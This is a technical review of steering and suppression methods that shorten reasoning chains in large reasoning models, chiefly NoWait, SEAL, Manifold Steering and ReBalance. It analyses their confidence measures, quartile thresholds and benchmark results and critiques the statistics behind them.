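A vector computed from a few examples also contains chance differences between them. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed one from 100 examples of very long, hesitant reasoning and 100 of concise reasoning, for a distilled 7-billion-parameter model whose hidden states have 3,584 numbers each. Removing this direction from the hidden states at first shortened the model's chains on MATH-500. As the strength increased, the chains stopped getting shorter and then returned almost to their original length, and in one case the model answered with an endless row of zeros. Huang and colleagues attribute this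 to the part of the vector that lies outside the few directions in which the states mainly vary. They find those directions with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and discard the rest of the vector. If the states in the two-dimensional example varied almost only in their first number, this step would turn (3, −2) into (3, 0).

With the cleaned vector, the model used 41 per cent fewer tokens on MATH-500, and accuracy barely changed, from 88.2 to 88.4 per cent. However, Huang and colleagues also used MATH-500 to choose how strongly to apply the vector. Applying it more strongly saved 77 per cent of the tokens but lowered accuracy. They also recorded the hesitant states at a "wait" in the middle of a chain and the concise states at the end of the question, so the vector may partly encode how far the model has got in its reasoning.

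### The methods in other hands

The rerun by Li and colleagues also included NoWait and SEAL, with these results on MATH-500:

| Model | Full chain | NoWait | Tokens saved | SEAL | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 79.6% | 78.0% | 41% | 78.6% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.8% | 86.8% | 33% | 90.6% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 92.8% | 28% | 93.4% | 17% |
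| QwQ-32B | 94.8% | 93.8% | 37% | 92.6% | 22% |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight cases. In five of those, the model solved at most eight fewer problems out of 500. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 15 fewer with NoWait, and QwQ-32B solved 11 fewer with SEAL.

For QwQ-32B, the original paper and the rerun report almost the same score with SEAL, 92.5 and 92.6 per cent. Without SEAL, the score was 91.1 per cent in the original and 94.8 in the rerun, so SEAL appears to raise accuracy in one paper and lower it in the other. The full chains were also shorter in the original, at 3,650 tokens against 4,535. A tighter length limit there could explain both differences. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SEAL raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the original paper's sampling test and by 0.8 in Li and colleagues' rerun, but lowered it by 0.4 in a test by Huang and colleagues. SEAL therefore has little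 effect on that model's accuracy, though it does save tokens.

The rerun of NoWait supports the finding that the ban does not reduce QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME. With the ban, the model solved as many problems from 2024 using 43 per cent fewer tokens, and solved three more from 2025. On OlympiadBench, however, its accuracy fell from 66.7 to 62.6 per cent and its reasoning chains got no shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench also fell by 4 points. SEAL lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that benchmark by 8.5 points, but slightly improved the two largest models.

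For Manifold Steering, Li and colleagues' table repeats Huang and colleagues' figures. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 88.2 to 88.4 per cent, but the table compares the 88.4 with a full-chain score of 89.8, which makes the method appear to lower the score. The table's Dynasor-CoT figures for the two distilled models also match Huang and colleagues' exactly on all four shared benchmarks, so they are evidently not from an independent rerun.

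### Do the words stand for low confidence?

Li and colleagues argue that NoWait and SEAL work because they suppress states of low confidence, and that their word lists catch only some of those states. To support this, they had the distilled 7-billion-parameter model solve MATH-500, computed the confidence of each step and assigned that value to every word in the step. The average was 0.82. These are some of the results:

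| Word or phrase | Mean confidence | Uses | Targeted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| think differently | 0.61 | 49 | SEAL |
| handshake | 0.64 | 8 | neither |
| pyramid | 0.64 | 6 | neither |
| maybe | 0.67 | 3,012 | NoWait |
| alternatively | 0.68 | 1,857 | both |
| I think | 0.69 | 866 | neither |
| but | 0.71 | 6,866 | NoWait |
| wait | 0.73 | 2,223 | both |
| hmm | 0.77 | 1,728 | NoWait |
| now | 0.82 | 1,734 | NoWait |

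Most of the targeted words occur in steps of below-average confidence, as does "I think", which the lists miss. But "handshake" and "pyramid" occur in steps with lower average confidence than "wait" does, even though they describe what a problem is about and don't signal doubt. Among thousands of rare words, some will have low averages by chance or because they come from one hard problem. The long tail of missed cues that Li and colleagues describe is therefore partly noise. NoWait also bans "now", which isn't associated with low confidence.

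Differences in wording could also explain the association. Steps that contain "wait" or "maybe" are mostly prose, which can be phrased in more ways than algebra, so their confidence can be low even when the model is not uncertain about the mathematics.

Li and colleagues also show that the model's confidence rises under both methods. This would happen whatever the mechanism, because removing steps with below-average confidence raises the average of the rest. NoWait can also raise confidence because banning a word increases the probabilities of the others. If "Wait" and "So" each have a probability of 0.4 and other words share 0.2, banning "Wait" raises "So" to 0.67 without changing the model's reasoning. This would affect the published curves only if the software read the probabilities after the ban.

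Cheng and colleagues tested whether confidence causally affects hesitation by changing confidence in Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3 32B and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. They made each model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 whenever it had proposed an answer, and built a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings. Adding the vector lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait" or similar by 22 to 34 percentage points, while subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes a similar effect, in which a confidence vector replaced "Wait" and "Alternatively" with words from detailed calculations.

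Confidence can thus influence hesitation, but Li and colleagues' explanation also requires that suppressing hesitation works by changing confidence. Cheng and colleagues built another vector from the difference between answers that ended the reasoning and answers that the model went on to question, a contrast similar to SEAL's. This vector changed the probability of hesitation words about as much as the confidence vector did, but reversing its sign moved the confidence ratings by only about 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence vector. The two vectors were almost at right angles. A method can therefore stop a model from writing "Wait" while barely changing its stated confidence.

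These ratings also measure something different from the token probabilities in Li and colleagues' table. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between an answer's token entropy and whether the model questioned or kept it.

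## Stepwise confidence and its variance in four models

NoWait and SEAL treat every hesitation alike, whereas Li and colleagues propose judging each step by the model's confidence. They interpret unstable confidence as a sign of overthinking and steady high confidence as a sign of underthinking. In March 2026 they released ReBalance, which uses these signs to steer a model, and they published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR the same year. Their evidence for the signs comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 7B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B.

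### Two numbers for each step

For a step of n tokens, the software computes stepwise confidence, a geometric mean, from logarithms:

c = exp((1/n) Σ ln max pₜ)

Here max pₜ is the highest probability in the distribution for token t. Confidence variance measures how far this number has moved over the last W steps:

v = (1/W) Σ (cⱼ − c̄)²

The sum runs over those W steps, and c̄ is their average confidence. ReBalance uses a window of two steps, which reduces the formula to

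v = (current confidence − previous confidence)² / 4

For example, steps with confidences of 0.90 and 0.80 give a variance of 0.0025. The first step of a chain has no predecessor, so its variance is 0.

Li and colleagues describe the variance as a measure of how often a model switches between lines of reasoning. When computed over two steps, it depends only on how much confidence changed between them. Moving from algebra to prose can change confidence as much as changing approach does.

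### The formal definition and the quartile rule

Li and colleagues first define overthinking and underthinking by the answers a model would give if its reasoning chain were stopped after each step. The stability index is the first step from which the answer is correct and never changes. If the answers are 12, 15, 12, 15, 15 and 15, and 15 is correct, the stability index is 4. Any steps after it are overthinking, here the fifth and sixth. A chain shows underthinking if it stops on a wrong answer when further steps would have led to the correct one.

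If 12 were the correct answer in this example, the chain would have no stability index, because it ends on 15. The definition therefore leaves out the harmful overthinking that Caldarella and colleagues measured, in which a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Underthinking is harder to observe, because a researcher would have to make the model continue past the end of its chain, preferably several times, to see whether it reaches the right answer.

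The definition also requires the correct answers, which a controller does not have while the model is writing. Li and colleagues therefore substitute a rule based on quartiles. They ran each model on 500 problems from MATH, computed both numbers for every step and found the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has these thresholds:

| | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
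|---|---|---|
| Stepwise confidence | 0.668 or less | 0.939 or more |
| Confidence variance | 0.0005 or less | 0.011 or more |

The rule tags a step as overthinking if its confidence is in the lowest quarter and its variance in the highest. It tags a step as underthinking if its confidence is in the highest quarter and its variance in the lowest. All other steps count as normal.

When confidence falls from 0.90 in one step to 0.62 in the next, the variance is 0.28² / 4, or 0.0196, and the rule tags the second step as overthinking. When confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.96, the variance is 0.000025, and the rule tags the second step as underthinking, even if both steps were necessary, routine arithmetic that the model did correctly.

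Li and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence is hard to quantify because models can also be consistently confident during normal reasoning. A result in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* suggests the same difficulty. Its confidence vector replaced "Wait" with words from detailed calculations, and one would expect high stepwise confidence from ordinary calculation as well as from a premature conclusion.

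For this model, a variance of 0.011 corresponds to a jump of about 0.21 between neighbouring steps. A step at 0.62 gets the overthinking tag only if the previous step was at about 0.83 or above, or at about 0.41 or below. Two low-confidence steps at 0.62 and 0.60 have almost no variance, so the second counts as normal. The tag mostly picks out sudden drops and misses reasoning that stays at a steady low confidence. The variance is 0 at the start of a chain, so a confident opening sentence already meets the conditions for underthinking.

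Quartiles are also relative to each model. A quarter of a model's steps fall in its lowest confidence quartile however well it reasons, so the share of tagged steps cannot measure how much it overthinks.

Li and colleagues also tried labels closer to the formal definition. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read the 1.5-billion-parameter model's steps one at a time and find the first that contained the correct answer. They labelled all earlier steps as underthinking (24,710 steps) and all later steps as overthinking (29,701 steps). But in most of the earlier steps the model is working towards the answer, and it may abandon that answer after first reaching it.

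The answer first appeared in the first tenth of the chain in 27 per cent of cases and in the last tenth in 16 per cent. Li and colleagues interpret the early peak as underthinking and the late peak as overthinking. By their definition, however, a chain that settles on the right answer in its first tenth and continues is clearly overthinking, while one that first reaches it in the last tenth and then stops may be doing neither.

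They compared the two sets of labels by using each to steer the model. Counting how many of the quartile rule's overthinking tags fall after the model has settled on the correct answer would test the rule more directly.

### Chains that were too long or too short

The main evidence that confidence tracks overthinking and underthinking comes from comparing whole reasoning chains. Li and colleagues ran each model normally and again with existing methods for shortening reasoning. If both answers were right and the second chain was shorter, they classed the question as overthinking. If only the original answer was right, they classed it as underthinking caused by the shortening.

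They then compared each group with "normal" responses. They do not say which chains these are, but the lengths suggest that faulty and normal chains were paired by question. In overthinking cases, the original chain would be faulty and the shortened chain normal, and in underthinking cases it would be the other way round.

The tables give confidence multiplied by 100 and variance multiplied by 1,000, with the normal group before the arrow:

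| Model | Confidence, normal → overthinking | Variance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.4 → 78.6 | 18.5 → 21.3 | 1,357 → 2,386 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90.0 → 81.8 | 11.0 → 23.0 | 2,809 → 5,995 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.6 → 88.1 | 8.7 → 12.1 | 5,763 → 8,819 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.0 → 75.4 | 16.1 → 22.1 | 3,712 → 6,377 |

| Model | Confidence, normal → underthinking | Variance | Length |
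|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 → 89.7 | 22.2 → 16.7 | 2,909 → 1,726 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.4 → 91.2 | 22.0 → 12.0 | 3,259 → 2,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.3 → 9.27 | 11.3 → 8.0 | 6,305 → 5,743 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.2 → 78.9 | 18.5 → 1.76 | 4,573 → 3,080 |

Two of the printed values look like misplaced decimal points. A confidence of 9.27 would mean that Qwen3-14B's top choice typically had a probability of only 9 per cent, so the intended figure is probably 92.7. QwQ-32B's variance of 1.76 is probably 17.6. The first correction reverses the direction of a difference in confidence, and the second reduces a very large drop in variance to a small one.

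With both corrections, all the differences are in the predicted direction. Confidence is 1.8 to 8.6 points lower in the overthinking groups than in the normal ones, and it varies more. In the underthinking groups, it is 2.7 to 8.8 points higher than in the normal ones and varies less.

Confidence does not rise steadily with model size. QwQ-32B, the largest model, has the lowest confidence in three of the four groups. No absolute threshold would work. QwQ-32B's underthinking group averages 78.9, below the 84.0 of one of its normal groups. A cut-off low enough to flag the underthinking group would also flag Qwen3-14B's overthinking group, at 88.1. This is a good reason to set thresholds separately for each model, as the quartile rule does, but separate thresholds don't resolve the overlap within QwQ-32B.

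The group averages also differ by much less than single steps vary. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two confidence quartiles are 27 points apart, while the averages of the overthinking and normal groups differ by 1.8 points. A single step's confidence is therefore a very weak indicator of which group a chain belongs to.

Li and colleagues do not give the number of chains in each group or any margin of error. The underthinking groups may be small, since they contain only questions whose answers changed from right to wrong when a shortening method was applied.

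### Did the shortening change the confidence?

If the pairing is as the lengths suggest, every comparison is between an original chain and a shortened one. In all eight, the shortened chains have higher confidence and lower variance. A much simpler explanation for both tables could then be that the shortening methods themselves raise confidence by removing hesitant steps, as NoWait and SEAL do.

The same figures allow a rough check. Comparing shortened chains only with other shortened chains, and original chains only with other originals, removes the effect of the method. If confidence marks the faults, it should rise in the middle column and fall in the last one:

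| Model | Shortened chains, right → wrong | Original chains, normal → overthinking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 80.4 → 89.7 | 85.1 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 90.0 → 91.2 | 82.4 → 81.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.6 → 92.7 | 85.3 → 88.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.0 → 78.9 | 76.2 → 75.4 |

Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model clearly fits the prediction in both columns, and it is the one Li and colleagues chose for the graph in their main text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the differences are about a point. Confidence is higher in Qwen3-14B's overthinking chains than in its normal ones, and lower in QwQ-32B's wrong shortened chains than in its correct shortened ones.

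This check could hide a real effect because the groups in each column now come from different questions. The questions a model no longer answers correctly when it thinks less may be harder, and harder questions lower confidence. Li and colleagues' pairs avoid that problem, but they don't separate the effect of overthinking or underthinking from the effect of the method. A cleaner design would have the unmodified model write many chains for each question and compare those that stopped too soon or went on too long with the rest.

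*Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a case that differs from the pattern Li and colleagues associate with underthinking. Its software monitors the confidence of each step in Qwen3-14B, with the thinking mode off, and at certain points makes the model reflect on its work. In one example at temperature 0, the chains with and without this intervention are identical until the first reflection. Confidence then rises in the chain with reflections, which reaches the right answer, and falls in the other, which reaches a wrong one. A single example can't establish a rule, but this one shows that a wrong answer can follow falling confidence and that further checking can prevent the error.

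### Long chains have less confident steps

Li and colleagues also measured how confidence relates to length in the four models' normal output. For each of 500 responses per model on MATH-500, they counted the words in the thinking section and recorded the lowest step confidence and the variance in confidence across all steps. The quartile rule instead uses the variance across two steps.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the responses on two measures. It is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

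| Model | Length and minimum confidence | Length and variance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.73 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.62 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.68 | 0.62 |
| QwQ-32B | −0.80 | 0.70 |

These correlations are strong, and their 95 per cent intervals are all far from zero. But the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so part of the correlation in the first column is inevitable. The same effect applies to DeepConf's score.

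In a simple model, each step's confidence is an independent draw from a single distribution, and about two thirds of the chains are between 0.45 and 2.2 times the typical length. The rank correlation between length and minimum confidence would then be about −0.5, even though confidence in this model is unrelated to the reasoning, because longer chains have more chances to include a low value. The measured correlations are stronger, but the part left to explain is much smaller than −0.80 suggests.

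This effect matters less for the variance, because the expected variance of independent draws barely changes with the number of draws once there are more than a few. Longer chains therefore seem to have more uneven confidence. This doesn't show that uneven confidence is linked to waste, since a problem may require a long chain.

### The effect of difficulty

Difficulty changes both numbers. Li and colleagues computed the quartiles separately for problems of different kinds, including the five difficulty levels of MATH. These are some of the results:

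| Model and problems | Confidence, lower quartile | Confidence, upper quartile | Variance, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, MATH level 1 | 0.748 | 0.928 | 0.0052 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH level 3 | 0.710 | 0.921 | 0.0069 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH level 5 | 0.692 | 0.911 | 0.0077 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.944 | 0.0067 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 0.668 | 0.939 | 0.0110 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 0.589 | 0.902 | 0.0093 |
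| 1.5B, GPQA | 0.565 | 0.828 | 0.0095 |
| 1.5B, StrategyQA | 0.612 | 0.858 | 0.0083 |

Within MATH, QwQ-32B's confidence falls with each difficulty level, and its variance rises or stays the same. Li and colleagues attribute this to broader exploration on harder problems. The pattern is less regular across benchmarks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's variance is highest on MATH, even though other benchmarks are harder.

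StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge, which Li and colleagues describe as simpler. The small model is nevertheless less confident on them than on MATH. One reason may be that its reasoning chains for StrategyQA contain more prose. The questions are also not easy for this model, which answers only 63 per cent correctly.

ReBalance sets its thresholds on MATH and uses them for every benchmark, so a benchmark's difficulty affects how often each tag can occur. On GPQA, more than a quarter of the small model's steps fall below the low-confidence threshold, and fewer than a quarter reach the high-confidence threshold. Steps therefore meet the low-confidence condition for overthinking more often on GPQA, where the model gets most questions wrong and probably needs more exploration. The thresholds also depend on the temperature setting.

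Difficulty can explain much of the correlation with length as well, since harder problems take more steps and lower the confidence of those steps. Part of a chain's length may also be set before the model writes it. The survey *Don't Overthink It* describes an experiment in which a linear formula, applied to the model's internal state for the question, predicted the number of reasoning tokens. Adding a vector for longer reasoning lengthened the chains and improved performance, while subtracting it shortened them and reduced performance. If the model's initial estimate of the work influences both length and confidence, the two will be correlated whether or not the extra length is useful.

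Difficulty cannot fully explain overthinking, though, since Guan and colleagues found large differences between one model's chains for the same question, even if some of these were sampling noise. One could also use their trial answers at each step boundary to test whether stepwise confidence at that point predicts a rise or fall in the answers' accuracy over the next stretch of reasoning.

### Does confidence persist from step to step?

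To justify a two-step window, Li and colleagues examined how confidence carries over from one step to the next. They labelled a step high if its confidence was at or above the model's median and low otherwise. Neighbouring steps had the same label 65 to 67 per cent of the time in all four models, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated steps.

They conclude that the preceding step is enough to infer the current state accurately. A prediction based on it would be right two times out of three. Comparing pairs of neighbouring steps cannot show whether earlier steps would improve that prediction.

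Some of the persistence may also come from differences between problems. If four fifths of the steps were high-confidence in every chain for an easy problem, and one fifth in every chain for a hard one, in random order, neighbouring steps would match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) even though no step influenced the next. The measured differences between MATH levels are much smaller than this, so some of the persistence probably arises within chains. Using each chain's own median as the threshold would show how much.

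### Reading confidence from the hidden states

ReBalance acts on hidden states, so it needs a layer where the hidden states of confident and hesitant steps differ. Li and colleagues searched for one with a linear probe, which predicted the confidence of a whole step from a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. They used the hidden state of the first token after the blank line that precedes each step. This hidden state contained between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. They reduced these to 64 with principal component analysis, which kept 83 to 90 per cent of the variation.

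They scored each layer by R², the share of the variation in confidence that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here ĉ is the predicted confidence and c̄ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In all four models, the score was highest in the middle to late layers. ReBalance steers at the layer with the highest score, which the software can find automatically.

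The first token of a step often indicates what kind of step will follow. A step that opens with "Wait" will probably be less confident than one that opens with an equation. The hidden state reflects which token the model has just written, so the probe may partly be detecting the opening word. This cannot be the full explanation, because the word's identity is available from the first layer and the probe's scores peak in much later layers.

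The probe also predicts confidence, not whether the model is overthinking or underthinking. Li and colleagues built one steering vector from steps before and after the first correct answer, and another from the quartile tags. The first had a length of 11.4 and the second 62.4. They infer from the shorter vector that labels based on the answer blur the boundary between overthinking and underthinking. But the quartile tags should be expected to give a longer vector, because they keep only steps from the two extremes of confidence, while the other labels use every step. The hidden states clearly separate high from low confidence, but it is much less clear how well they separate useful steps from wasted ones.

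### Other model families

All four models are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, although Li and colleagues write that their comparison covers three model families. The two distilled models and QwQ-32B come from one generation and have similar confidence distributions, while Qwen3-14B, from the next generation, has a clearly different one. Li and colleagues also cite the DEER paper's observation that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a model outside Qwen, has uniformly low confidence. However, DEER measures confidence in trial answers, so this observation may not apply to the running text.

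*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B in an answer predicted both its error rate and when it would decline to answer. The model typically declined when its confidence was below about 39 per cent. This supports using answer confidence outside the Qwen family, but the paper did not test confidence in the steps that lead to an answer.

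*From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) comes closer, because it measures confidence in intermediate calculations. It takes the entropy of each number that the model computes, finds the highest value H in the solution and converts it to a confidence of e^(−H). An even choice between two tokens gives 0.5. The table shows how many answers exceeded that value after standard training on chains of thought and reinforcement learning, and after the paper's own training, which aims to calibrate confidence:

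| Model and training | Wrong answers above 0.5 | Right answers above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 24.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, calibrated | 15.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated | 10.4% | 16.7% |

After standard training, Qwen's confident calculations were about as common in wrong answers as in right ones, while Llama's were slightly more common in wrong ones. Llama's wrong answers were also twice as likely as Qwen's to pass the cut-off. After calibrated training, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better in the same Llama model. The meaning of a confidence level therefore depends on a model's training as well as its family, so thresholds fitted to one version may not suit the next.

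## ReBalance, which steers hidden states by confidence

Like SEAL, ReBalance adds a vector to the model's hidden states. SEAL uses the same vector and strength at every step, while ReBalance recalculates the direction and strength each time from stepwise confidence and its variance. It pushes the model to commit to its current line of reasoning after a hesitant step and to explore after a very confident one.

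### From 500 problems to one vector

The preparation takes one pass over the calibration problems. Li and colleagues have the model solve 500 randomly chosen problems from MATH and tag its steps with the quartile rule, which labels a step as overthinking if its confidence is low and unstable and as underthinking if it is high and steady. For each tagged step, the software stores the hidden state of the step's first token at one layer. It then averages the states in each group and takes the difference:

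S = (μₒ − μᵤ) / ‖μₒ − μᵤ‖

Here μₒ is the average state of the overthinking steps and μᵤ is the average state of the underthinking steps. Dividing by the distance between them gives S a length of 1, so a weight of 5 moves a hidden state by 5 units. The vector points from underthinking to overthinking, so adding it should make the model explore more and subtracting it should make the model commit. SEAL's vector points the opposite way, from hesitation to calculation, and SEAL sorts the steps using a list of words, while ReBalance uses only confidence.

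The software steers at the layer where a linear probe best predicts confidence. Li's *ReBalance Steering Vectors* recommends layer 19 for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, layer 22 for the 7-billion one and layer 58 for QwQ-32B. SEAL uses nearly the same depths. The exact layer does not seem critical, because steering at every depth that Li and colleagues tried on the 7-billion-parameter model and QwQ-32B saved tokens without lowering accuracy. Middle to late layers worked best.

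While the model solves a new problem, ReBalance treats each blank line as the end of a step. It then computes that step's confidence and the variance of confidence over the last two steps, and converts them into a weight α. At the first token of the next step, it replaces the hidden state H with H + αS. It doesn't directly change the rest of the step, but the later tokens depend on the shifted state.

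ReBalance takes very little computation, because the model already produces the probabilities it uses. The 7-billion-parameter model generated 78.5 tokens per second with steering and 80.2 without. On AIME 2024, the average time per problem fell from 175 to 115 seconds. TrimR, a rival method in which a second language model checks the reasoning, shortened QwQ-32B's reasoning chains more than ReBalance did but nearly doubled the time per problem.

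### The control function

The weight comes from this formula:

α = sign(c − τ) × B(c, v) × tanh |c − τ|

Here c is stepwise confidence, v is confidence variance and τ is the upper quartile of confidence on the 500 problems. The first factor is −1 when c is below the threshold τ, which pushes towards commitment, and +1 when c is above it, which pushes towards exploration. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost equal to its input for small numbers and never exceeds 1, so the push grows smoothly with the distance from the threshold. The amplitude B sets the scale of the push.

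For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, τ is 0.939, which gives these weights:

| Confidence of the last step | Weight, as a multiple of B | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.31 | commitment |
| 0.80 | −0.14 | commitment |
| 0.90 | −0.04 | commitment |
| 0.96 | +0.02 | exploration |
| 1.00 | +0.06 | exploration |

The variance enters through the amplitude:

B = Bₘ + (Bₒ − Bₘ) × ψₒ + (Bᵤ − Bₘ) × ψᵤ

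The two gates, ψₒ and ψᵤ, lie between 0 and 1. ψₒ approaches 1 as a step moves deep into the overthinking range, and ψᵤ does the same for underthinking. Outside both ranges, B stays close to the moderate value Bₘ. For example, when confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.62, the step is in the overthinking range, so ψₒ rises toward 1 and the weight is about −0.31 times an amplitude near Bₒ.

Li and colleagues derive two of the three amplitudes from the hidden states. They project the states onto S and mark the midpoint between the two group averages. Bₘ is based on the distance from the overthinking average to this midpoint. Bₒ is the distance from the midpoint to the most extreme overthinking step, so a push of that size would move every overthinking step at least to the midpoint. The actual push is smaller because the formula multiplies Bₒ by the tanh factor.

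They found no similar rule for Bᵤ, so for every model they set it to the same small fraction of the distance between the averages, apparently one tenth.

### Most steps get a push towards commitment

The threshold is an upper quartile, so three quarters of the steps on the calibration problems fall below it. The formula pushes all of those steps towards commitment, including the many that the quartile rule counts as normal. Measured in confidence, the steering does not always move the state away from the nearer of the two faults, although Li and colleagues say it does. A step at 0.90 is much closer to the underthinking threshold (0.939) than to the overthinking one (0.668), but the formula still pushes it towards commitment.

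The two directions also differ in strength. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the push towards exploration is at most 0.06 times the amplitude, while every step in the lowest quartile gets a push of at least 0.26 times the amplitude in the other direction. If Bᵤ is a tenth of the distance between the averages and Bₘ is at least half that distance, the amplitude shrinks as a step enters the underthinking range, although the researchers describe it as growing there. It is unclear from the notes on the released vectors how the weights work in practice, because the sample command sets a steering coefficient of −1 and Li does not explain how it combines with the changing weight.

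The number of steps the software pushes in each direction also depends on the problems and the temperature. The small model is less confident on GPQA, so the software pushes well over three quarters of its steps towards commitment. On MATH-500, the upper quartile of confidence was 1.00 at a temperature of 0.6 and 0.98 at 0.8. The main experiments used 0.7, so more than a quarter of their MATH-500 steps probably exceeded 0.939.

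Small as it is, the push towards exploration seems to matter. Here are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores for different values of Bᵤ:

| Setting | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Tokens, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.6% | 76.0% | 41.2% | 8,785 |
| Bᵤ = 0 | 82.0% | 78.1% | 39.4% | 7,147 |
| Bᵤ = 0.1 (default) | 83.0% | 78.3% | 43.9% | 7,235 |
| Bᵤ = 0.2 | 83.6% | 80.5% | 44.2% | 7,923 |
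| Bᵤ = 0.5 | 81.4% | 77.7% | 41.3% | 8,773 |

With Bᵤ at zero, the model solved about 30 fewer of OlympiadBench's 675 problems than with the default, and did worse than with no steering. Its GSM8K score hardly changed. Both results fit the idea that hard problems need more exploration. However, the difference between two single runs on 675 problems has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so the 4.5-point drop is suggestive but not conclusive. The chains also stayed almost the same length, so any extra exploration must have replaced other reasoning.

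### Results on nine benchmarks

Li and colleagues computed one vector and one control function per model and used them for every benchmark. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without and with ReBalance, followed by the share of tokens saved:

| Benchmark | Distilled 1.5B | Distilled 7B | Qwen3-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.6 → 83.0 (23%) | 89.8 → 92.6 (22%) | 93.8 → 94.0 (19%) | 94.8 → 95.2 (19%) |
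| GSM8K | 76.0 → 78.3 (25%) | 89.2 → 91.6 (17%) | 95.1 → 96.3 (35%) | 96.3 → 96.8 (14%) |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 → 72.5 (30%) | 85.0 → 92.5 (27%) | 95.0 → 100 (28%) | 87.5 → 95.0 (14%) |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 → 33.3 (14%) | 46.7 → 53.3 (17%) | 66.7 → 73.3 (13%) | 66.7 → 70.0 (28%) |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 → 26.7 (16%) | 30.0 → 40.0 (7%) | 56.7 → 56.7 (16%) | 53.3 → 63.3 (8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2 → 43.9 (18%) | 56.1 → 57.0 (17%) | 60.6 → 66.3 (3%) | 66.7 → 68.6 (10%) |
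| GPQA Diamond | 17.1 → 21.7 (21%) | 33.8 → 39.4 (30%) | 60.6 → 67.2 (22%) | 63.1 → 67.2 (15%) |
| StrategyQA | 63.2 → 67.7 (8%) | 88.1 → 88.9 (11%) | 94.2 → 94.3 (3%) | 93.6 → 95.7 (3%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.5 → 22.5 (7%) | 44.0 → 46.5 (12%) | 83.5 → 84.6 (14%) | 87.5 → 88.3 (15%) |

Accuracy never fell, and the chains became shorter in all 36 cases. Many of the individual gains are small. On MATH-500, the two larger models solved one and two more problems. The headline gain of 10 points amounts to three problems on AIME or four on AMC. Still, so many improvements with no losses would be unlikely by chance.

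Of the methods compared, ReBalance was the most accurate on MATH-500 for all four models, but others saved more tokens. NoThinking, a prompt that fills the thinking section with a statement that thinking is finished, cut Qwen3-14B's output on MATH-500 by 41 per cent with no loss of accuracy, but it made the distilled models much less accurate. On AMC, however, SEAL scored 75.0 per cent with the smallest model, against 72.5 for ReBalance. On AIME 2024, DEER matched ReBalance's 70.0 per cent with QwQ-32B and used 14 per cent fewer tokens.

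One test used Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B, a model from outside the Qwen family. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 73.3 to 76.7 per cent, a difference of one problem, with 35 per cent fewer tokens. On GSM8K, its accuracy fell from 94.5 to 94.3 per cent with 29 per cent fewer tokens.

### Chains that finish before the limit

The software cut off every response at 16,000 tokens, so a method that shortens reasoning chains can raise accuracy by letting more of them finish, even if the model reasons no better.

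This effect could be large on AIME 2025. In one set of runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 16.7 per cent of the problems without steering, and its responses averaged 14,556 tokens. If the responses that finished averaged 8,000 tokens, only 18 per cent finished. With ReBalance, the model solved 30 per cent of the problems and its responses averaged 8,140 tokens, so at least 49 per cent must have finished.

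The GPQA scores are another sign of unfinished chains. The same model scored below chance both without steering (17.1 per cent) and with ReBalance (21.7 per cent), so many responses must have contained no usable answer.

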